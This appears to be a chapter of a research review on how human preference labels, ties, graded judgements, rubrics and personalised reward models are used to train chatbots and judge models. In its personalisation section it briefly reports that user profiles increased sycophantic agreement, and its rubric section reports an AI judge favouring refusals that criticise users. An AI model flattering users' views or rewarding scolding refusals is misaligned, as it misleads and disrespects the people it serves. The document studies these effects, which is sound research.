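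The longer scale makes equal scores less likely, so it works a little like removing a tie button. For Llama 3 70B, the share of ties fell by about 15 percentage points, and 72% of that drop went to the answer GPT-4 preferred. For InternLM2.5, it fell by 35 points, but only 49% of that drop went to GPT-4's choice, which is about what chance would produce. Whether it is worth making a judge break its ties therefore depends on the judge, just as it depended on the person in Peirce and Jastrow's experiments. However, GPT-4's preferences aren't the truth, so a judge could also score badly here because its preferences differ from GPT-4's.

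Equal scores are weak evidence that two answers are equally good, since answers of quite different quality can both get a 4. Unequal scores can also mislead, because a one-point difference may be due to chance. When Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate the same answer ten times with some randomness in its output, the most consistent judges gave their most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40–50%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes the same inconsistency across several kinds of text and calls the ratings almost arbitrary in the worst case.

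Girrbach and colleagues suggest using the probabilities behind the score, much as Bai and colleagues did for A and B. If $p_i$ is the probability the judge gives to the score $i$, the new score is

$$S=\sum_i i\,p_i$$

A judge that assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5 would rate the answer 4.4. This score stays the same on every run, and two answers will almost never tie. Using it raised some judges' average accuracy in picking the preferred answer by up to five percentage points compared with using a ten-point scale and breaking ties at random.

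The tests excluded every pair that people or GPT-4 had called a tie. They therefore show that the finer scores help when one answer is better, but not whether a gap such as 4.40 against 4.38 means anything when neither is. A developer who picks the answer with the higher score is still forcing a choice, even though the judge was not asked to make one.

### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

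Developers usually choose the language model judge whose ratings agree most with people's. Guerdan and colleagues argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can select the wrong judge if people and judges each have to give a single rating. They prefer to compare response sets, which contain every rating a person or judge considers reasonable.

Take a comment that 20% of raters consider toxic, 50% consider not toxic, and 30% think could reasonably go either way. If those 30% have to pick one label and split evenly, 35% of all raters will pick "toxic". The table shows two other groups of raters who would produce the same picks.

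| Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Pick "toxic" | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 35% | 70% |

A moderator who wants to remove any comment that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic should remove the comment in the first and third cases and leave it up in the second. The moderator can't tell from the picks which case applies.

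The researchers' proof generalises this example. They write the picks as

$$\mathbf{O}=\mathbf{F}\boldsymbol{\theta}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ lists the share of raters with each response set, $\mathbf{O}$ lists the share who pick each option, and $\mathbf{F}$ describes how raters with a given response set choose among its members. $\mathbf{F}$ has a row for every option and a column for every response set. A rater who accepts only "toxic" always picks it, so that column is (1, 0). The column for "not toxic" is (0, 1), and the one for raters who accept both is a blend of the two, (0.5, 0.5) in the example. Because of this, one can move raters out of "both" and into the two single-option groups without changing the picks at all. A yes-or-no question has two options and three response sets, and a five-point scale has five options and 31 response sets, so the picks never contain enough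 information.

The exception is what the researchers call a fully specified task, which gives every possible response set its own option. Adding "maybe" does this for the toxicity question. The researchers suggest an unambiguously defined "tie" option for comparing two answers. MultiPref's tie option alone may not be enough, since an annotator could choose it when the two answers are equally good or when either verdict is defensible.

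The missing information matters because a judge may choose differently from people when both labels seem reasonable. Suppose Judge 1 has the same response sets as the raters in the first row but always picks "toxic" in those cases. It picks "toxic" in 50% of runs, while the raters pick it 35% of the time. Judge 2 never accepts both labels and picks "toxic" in 35% of runs. A developer who compares only these rates will prefer Judge 2, because its rate matches the raters'. But half the raters would accept "toxic", as would Judge 1 in half its runs, so Judge 1 would remove the comment, as the raters would, while Judge 2 would leave it up.

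Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks built from existing data. The judges rated online comments for toxicity in one task, decided whether one sentence follows from another in three, and checked factual accuracy in another. In four more, they rated summaries for relevance, coherence, factual consistency and fluency. In the last two, they rated whether replies in a conversation used the relevant knowledge and whether they were understandable. For each task, every judge rated 200 items ten times in both formats.

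In an August 2025 version of the study, eight judges settled doubtful cases very differently. When a judge picked "not fluent" for a summary, the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53% across judges. On the same task, one common way of comparing picks selected GPT-3.5 Turbo as the best judge, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

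The published version covers nine commercial models. Judges selected by their agreement with people's single ratings performed up to 31% worse in use than those selected with response sets. In an example on the researchers' code page, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came fourth in the ranking based on single ratings.

The 31% loss was the largest, and in some tasks both methods selected the same judge. The loss also depends on how a developer measures agreement. Comparing the majority's picks worked badly even when few raters accepted a second option. Comparing the full distribution of picks did nearly as well as using response sets, until about 20–30% of the raters who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one.

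Nobody knows whether real raters are above or below that level on these tasks, because the existing data contained only single ratings. Guerdan and colleagues had to model the response sets, trying values from the range they had measured in the judges. They also chose toxic-comment items on which people disagreed, so the effect could be smaller on a more ordinary sample. The experiment therefore shows that relying on single ratings can lead to choosing a poor judge under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

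None of the 11 tasks compared two chatbot answers either, but the same reasoning applies to preference labels and suggests how tie-break cues could spread. If annotators pick the longer answer whenever they see no difference, a judge model that does the same will agree with them more often than one that judges quality equally well but breaks ties at random. A developer who trusts the first judge because of its high agreement score and has it label a million new pairs will carry the preference for longer answers into a much larger dataset.

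## What can be collected instead, and does it help?

To train on more than a winner and a loser, a developer has to change both what annotators record and how the loss function uses it. The smallest change is to add a tie option and give ties their own probability.

### A loss function that accepts ties

The annotator chooses A, B or tie, which takes no longer than choosing A or B. Training then lowers $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the Rao-Kupper formula gives to the annotator's choice. With θ at 3, the loss for a tie is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.40 when they are two points apart, so training on a tie pulls the scores together.

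Liu and colleagues, who proved that random tie-breaking shrinks score gaps, also tried this loss in training. They used direct preference optimisation, which takes the score gap from the chatbot itself:

$$\Delta=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(A)$ is the probability that the chatbot writes answer A, and $\pi_0(A)$ is the probability that the starting model writes it. An answer's score rises as the chatbot becomes more likely to write it.

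Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B had labelled few pairs in Anthropic's data as ties, so the team mixed these with randomly chosen untied pairs in different proportions. It trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with and without the new loss, which accepts ties. The language model that hadn't labelled the ties judged the results. The version trained with the new loss won more often as the share of ties rose. With Llama's ties, it won more than half the time whenever ties made up over a fifth of the data. If the team used all 847 of Llama's ties, a dataset that was one-fifth ties would hold only about 4,200 of Anthropic's 160,000 pairs.

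The new loss had a clear advantage when the data contained only ties, but this is an odd test. Training usually starts from the reference model, where every gap is zero, which is already the best value for a tie. If it did here, the chatbot trained with the new loss should hardly have changed, and the test compared a nearly untrained model with one trained to treat every close call as a clear win. The result suggests that treating close calls as wins did harm, but not that the new loss helped the chatbot learn from ties.

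Liu and colleagues also adjusted the loss for data without ties, to offset the shrinkage. With θ set to 5, a very small model's accuracy at predicting Anthropic's labels rose from 53% to 60%. Their theorem doesn't explain this gain, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random tie-breaking doesn't change that order. A θ of 5 would also mean that people call two equally good answers a tie two-thirds of the time.

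Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarisation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. For summaries, people had originally chosen the winners, but the team used a trained model to find the closest pair for each post.

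Adding these ties to ordinary direct preference optimisation, which requires a winner in every pair, made the translations and summaries worse. Adding them with a loss that accepts ties left quality about the same as training on clear pairs alone, and kept the model closer to its starting point. It also helped the model recognise other ties. A translation model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties, and it usually predicted with near certainty that one of two tied translations would win. When ties were added with the Rao-Kupper loss, it correctly classified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

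Chen and colleagues also tried a formula published by Davidson in 1970, in which the odds of A winning rather than B are always $e^{\Delta}$, however common ties are. If annotators behave as Davidson assumed, a developer can drop the ties, use the ordinary loss and recover the true preference strength, whereas under Rao and Kupper's formula, dropping the ties exaggerates the preference strength. The two versions performed similarly, so the experiments don't show which formula describes people better.

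*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats a tie as one grade among several, so it doesn't need θ, and finds that mixing in some ties helps the reward model. *Reward Lightning* (2026) applies a loss that accepts ties to video. According to the paper, the plain Bradley-Terry loss often leaves sizeable gaps between the scores of tied videos, while the new loss keeps those gaps near zero.

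Annotators can overuse a tie option. Liu and colleagues got slightly weaker results with ties labelled by Qwen, and suspect that it called too many pairs equal. A developer could reduce the damage by estimating a separate θ for each annotator, so that someone who calls many ties counts as less sensitive to differences. Neither team did this. Chen and colleagues set θ to 3 by assuming that equally good answers tie half the time.

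### Ties that cancel out a cue

A developer can also create ties to stop a model from relying on a cue such as length. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a winning answer, change only the cue, and pair the new version with the original. They pick the winner of each pair at random and train with the ordinary loss. Over many pairs the random wins cancel out, so the model learns that the cue has no value.

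In one experiment, a model with a billion parameters recommended one of two invented hotels. The better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the building's age, also tended to favour the better hotel in training but favoured the worse one in the test. The model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time when 500 randomly chosen ties were added to the training data, and 92.1% of the time when the added ties were the 500 in which it had scored the two hotels furthest apart. In a second experiment, where the misleading detail was the number of emojis in an answer, selecting ties by the same method raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%.

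Selection helps because a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally. A tie between answers whose scores differ by two points pushes against the cue nearly eight times as hard as one where they differ by 0.2, if both pairs differ equally in the cue. A developer with ties from annotators could apply the same rule by concentrating on pairs that annotators call equal but the reward model scores far apart.

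That would be riskier with real ties. Moya and colleagues knew their pairs were equal because they had built them that way, whereas an annotator who calls two number theory answers equal may have missed an error. It is also harder to build ties that differ only in length than ties that differ only in emojis, since cutting an answer by half usually removes some of its content. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for ordinary preference data.

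### Grades of preference

Collecting grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" takes little extra effort, because the annotator has already read both answers. Deciding how to use them is harder. Llama 2's developers added a margin to the loss based on the grade, while Llama 3's dropped the pairs with the weakest grades.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared the margin loss with two other losses on the same human labels. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, with three grades of preference in each direction. They could mark both answers as invalid but couldn't call a tie. The researchers ruled out ties to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look harder for small differences.

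Near-ties still appeared when the team averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the average. The result was zero for 22% of pairs, typically because annotators had disagreed. The team dropped these pairs, along with another 10% of tasks on which even the three closest grades were far apart. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that increase is automatic, since the team had removed the pairs on which people disagreed.

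The third loss in the comparison multiplies the ordinary one by the grade $m$, which runs from 1 to 3:

$$-m\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Under the scaled loss, a "much better" label counts as three "slightly better" ones. If the preferred answer already scores one point higher, the ordinary loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.27, whatever the grade. Adding a margin of $m$ raises the gradient to 0.50 for "slightly better" and 0.88 for "much better". The scaled loss gives 0.27 and 0.81, so the grade makes more difference than it does with a margin.

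| Loss | Reward model trained from scratch | Reward model first trained on ratings | Chatbot's score on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The first two columns of scores come from RewardBench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The last column comes from chatbots trained directly on the preference pairs with each loss. The scaled loss improved the reward model by about a point, but the differences between the chatbots were far smaller than the margin of error of nearly three points in each direction. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the scaled loss because of the earlier comparison.

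Wang and colleagues didn't test whether dropping the near-ties helped. Their data also gives a reason to force a choice. Annotators rated each answer for helpfulness before comparing the two, and when the combined ratings were equal, the comparison still favoured one answer in 45.5% of cases. Annotators apparently noticed differences too small to change a rating, although a shared cue such as length could have produced the same pattern.

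### Several opinions about each answer

Averaging grades hides whether annotators agreed. If two people strongly prefer the long necklace answer and two strongly prefer the short one, the average is the same as if all four saw no difference. Zhang and colleagues kept every label and trained a reward model to predict the mean and variance of each answer's score.

The score gap then has a range too. In their model, an annotator declares a tie if the gap is within 0.5 of zero, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference if it is larger. Training brings the predicted share of each verdict closer to the share of annotators who gave it.

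A single score can't distinguish between two pairs that both have an average gap of zero, even if people disagree much more about one than the other. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.4, about 79% of people call the pair a tie and almost nobody has a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 1.5, only 26% call it a tie and 32% have a significant preference, half of them in each direction.

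For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the share of people giving each rating from 1 to 5. An answer counts as divisive if the model predicts that ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely.

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each model identified strongly divided pairs. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

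| Reward model | Dataset | Predicts annotators' choices | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | MultiPref | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | MultiPref | 53.3% | 0.55 |
| New mean-and-variance method | MultiPref | 66.4% | 0.62 |
| Single score, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | HelpSteer2 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| New mean-and-variance method | HelpSteer2 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
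| Shares of each rating | HelpSteer2 | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The best new model on each dataset improved on the single-score model in the table by 0.16. On MultiPref, the gain is only 0.12 compared with Skywork's larger reward model. The mean-and-variance method provided the extra information and still predicted individual choices as well as a single score did. But even an AUROC of 0.65 means the model puts a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

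The earlier method comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), who studied hidden context, meaning facts about annotators or their circumstances that affect their choices but aren't in the data. According to Dsouza and Kovatchev, Siththaranjan and colleagues argued that combining everyone's labels favours the majority and ignores minority preferences. The earlier method's loss uses only the winner of each pair, not ties or grades. It did much worse than the new method at predicting choices, which suggests that human ties and grades are useful in training. The new method also allows for similar answers getting similar scores, so the improvement may not come only from the labels.

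Hiring several annotators per pair is expensive. With a budget of 40,000 judgements, a developer can collect one judgement on each of 40,000 pairs or four on each of 10,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that a distributional model saves money in the long run because it can estimate disagreement on new pairs, so the developer doesn't have to hire several people to label each one.

Collecting more judgements may still not produce a winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev combined two annotators' ratings with their comparisons, which gave four judgements per pair. On pairs that had strongly divided annotators in direct comparisons, agreement rose from −0.69 to −0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance. These pairs went from strong disagreement to no clear answer, and the researchers think merging the labels has much the same effect as discarding the pairs. The extra judgements are therefore of little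 use to a developer who only wants a winner, but more useful to one who wants to know which questions divide people.

### Separate labels for separate qualities

An annotator who finds one necklace answer more thorough and the other quicker to read could record both opinions. HelpSteer2's annotators similarly rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict all five ratings by reducing the squared error on each.

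Wang and colleagues found that training a reward model on ratings of five qualities, rather than helpfulness alone, didn't make it better at picking the preferred answer. The model trained on all five scored 92.4 on RewardBench, and the one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. The five ratings do give a developer more information about an answer, such as that it is wordy but simple.

The helpfulness model also did about as well as the best model trained from scratch on forced comparisons, which scored 92.7. Its annotators could give two answers the same rating, and this didn't noticeably hurt the reward model. But in nearly every item in this kind of test, one answer is better than the other, so the scores can't show which format works better for questions like the necklace one.

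To train a chatbot, the developer usually has to combine several ratings into one number. In the pet question, suppose one answer gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, while the other gets 1 and 0. If the total score is helpfulness minus λ times harm, the first answer wins when λ is below 1 and the second wins when it is above 1. A single preference label reflects the annotator's own λ. With separate ratings, the developer sets λ openly and can change it later without paying for new labels.

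Liu and colleagues mention a system by Dai and colleagues (2023) that trains a "cost model" for harm alongside the reward model for helpfulness. Separate labels for helpfulness and harm can't settle disagreements about either one, though. People who disagree about disciplining pets may also disagree about how harmful an answer is.

### Reasons and rubrics

Annotators can also explain their choices. Wang and colleagues collected written justifications and trained models to write one before naming the better answer. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for models trained only to name the better answer. The researchers caution that the dataset was small and the explanations free-form, and that more structured guidance might give different results.

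A rubric is a structured alternative. Somebody writes a list of items that an annotator or AI judge can check in a single answer, such as "names at least three factors" or "asks who the gift is for". If $c_k$ is 1 when the answer meets item $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$S=\sum_k w_k c_k$$

where $w_k$ is the item's weight. The developer can use this score as a reward directly, or turn score differences into preference labels. Two answers can get equal scores, and a later reader can see why one beat the other. The main costs are writing suitable items for many different prompts and checking each of them.

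Checkable items can also show which features are favoured in overall judgements. Zhang and colleagues took MultiPref pairs on which annotators had disagreed and used a language model to mark features of the refusals in them. For each feature, they then counted how often an AI judge, asked for an overall verdict, preferred the refusal that had it.

| Feature of the refusal | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
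| Encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Suggests a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticises the user's request or values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| States plainly that it can't comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The judge's overall verdicts favoured refusals that criticised the user, which few developers would deliberately reward. Criticism may not have caused those wins, since it may occur alongside other features. A developer can still notice this pattern in a table of items, but would probably miss it in a list of winners. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these items, so their results support using rubrics to inspect preferences, but not to train models.

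### Three records of the necklace pair

The table shows what three of these methods might record for the long and short necklace answers. The votes, ratings and rubric are invented.

| Method | Record | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Four annotators, all labels kept | One vote each for "long is significantly better", "long is slightly better", "short is slightly better" and "short is significantly better" | Equal average scores with a wide range |
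| Separate ratings out of 5 | Long: helpfulness 4, verbosity 5. Short: helpfulness 4, verbosity 1 | The model predicts each rating, and the developer weighs them |
| Rubric | "Explains several factors": long only. "Under 100 words": short only | A tie if both items have the same weight |

A forced choice would record only "long" or "short". The votes show that people disagree, the ratings show that the answers are equally helpful but differ in length, and the rubric shows exactly what each answer does.

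The rubric also lets its writer, rather than the annotator, decide how much each quality counts. If explaining factors is worth two points and brevity one, the long answer wins, and swapping the weights reverses the result. But a rubric can also give credit for qualities that neither answer has. With a third item for asking what the recipient usually wears, a reply that asks this and briefly explains the main factors could beat both original answers. Comparing only those two answers can't show a developer that such a reply would be better.

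### Reward models for groups or individuals

If some people like detail and others like brevity, the developer can give each group or person their own scores. The probability that person $u$ prefers A becomes

$$P_u(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r_u(A)-r_u(B)\big)$$

Suppose 60% of readers score the long answer to the necklace question two points above the short one, and 40% do the reverse. A single reward model trained on all their choices would learn a gap of about 0.3 in favour of the long answer, which matches neither group. A reward model with two groups could learn both preferences if readers can be assigned to the right group.

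Annotators do the same task as before, but the developer has to record who made each choice and collect enough choices from each person or group. A new user must also reveal their preferences, for example by comparing a few answers or filling in a profile.

Dsouza and Kovatchev describe a method by Poddar and colleagues (2024) that infers a user's hidden preferences and performed 10–25% better than existing approaches. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this and other work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreement, in which researchers decided which features users would disagree about and how often. Real annotators are harder to sort into groups, especially if their choices change when they judge the same pair again.

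Personalisation can also reinforce what a user already believes. A model can save someone time by learning that they like short answers, but it will become more sycophantic if it learns that they like hearing their political views confirmed. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, adding a user profile increased inappropriate agreement, which suggests that this risk exists even without a personalised reward model.

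A developer could limit personal scores to style and use shared standards for facts and contested questions. Personal style scores would still cover much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where level of detail was the most common cause. But the line between style and substance isn't always clear, since a user who prefers short answers may stop seeing the qualifications that make a medical or political answer accurate.

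### Which results come from human labels?

Most tests of loss functions that accept ties used ties that no person had marked. Graded scales and score distributions have better evidence from human labels, but much of it concerns reward models rather than the chatbots that users talk to.

| Method | Source of the labels tested | Did the researchers train a chatbot or text model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-accepting loss, Liu and colleagues | Human winners, with ties from language models | Yes, a small one |
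| Tie-accepting loss, Chen and colleagues | Automatic scores for translations; human winners and model-selected ties for summaries | Yes |
| Constructed ties, Moya and colleagues | Invented hotels and edited answers | Yes, a small one |
| Margin and scaled losses, Wang and colleagues | Human grades | Yes, with no clear difference between losses |
| Score distributions, Zhang and colleagues | Human grades, ratings and ties | No |
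| Five separate ratings, Wang and colleagues | Human ratings | No, only the reward model |
| Personalised reward models, Poddar and colleagues | Simulated disagreement | Reward models only |
| Checkable features, Zhang and colleagues | A language model's marks on answers that divided people | No |

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the main exception to the lack of ties labelled by humans, since MultiPref's annotators could mark ties and the new reward model was trained on them. Its aim was to find pairs that annotators disagreed on, whereas Liu and colleagues aimed to correct the size of score gaps.

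### What should a developer do with a divided pair?

Knowing that people disagree doesn't tell a developer how the chatbot should answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing pairs of answers from training when annotators disagree about them, or treating those pairs specially. They leave training on score distributions to future work.

A developer can subtract a penalty for disagreement from each answer's average score. Suppose an answer defending legal euthanasia averages 4 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a balanced answer averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The one-sided answer has the higher average, but if the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each, the balanced answer wins by 3.2 to 2.5. The annotators' labels don't determine how large the penalty should be, so the developer has to decide how much a minority's objections should count.

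The penalty would also be wrong for some pairs. A plain statement that slavery is wrong shouldn't lose points because a few annotators object to it. For an underspecified prompt, the developer might want the chatbot to ask a question or cover several readings. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the AI judge gave answers covering several readings an average of 8.5 out of 10, and gave asking a question 6.9. Users who want a quick answer to a simple question may disagree with that ranking.

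Disagreement can also come from ignorance. If annotators disagree about whether the Sieve of Eratosthenes finds generators, the developer should ask a number theorist rather than train the chatbot to represent both opinions.
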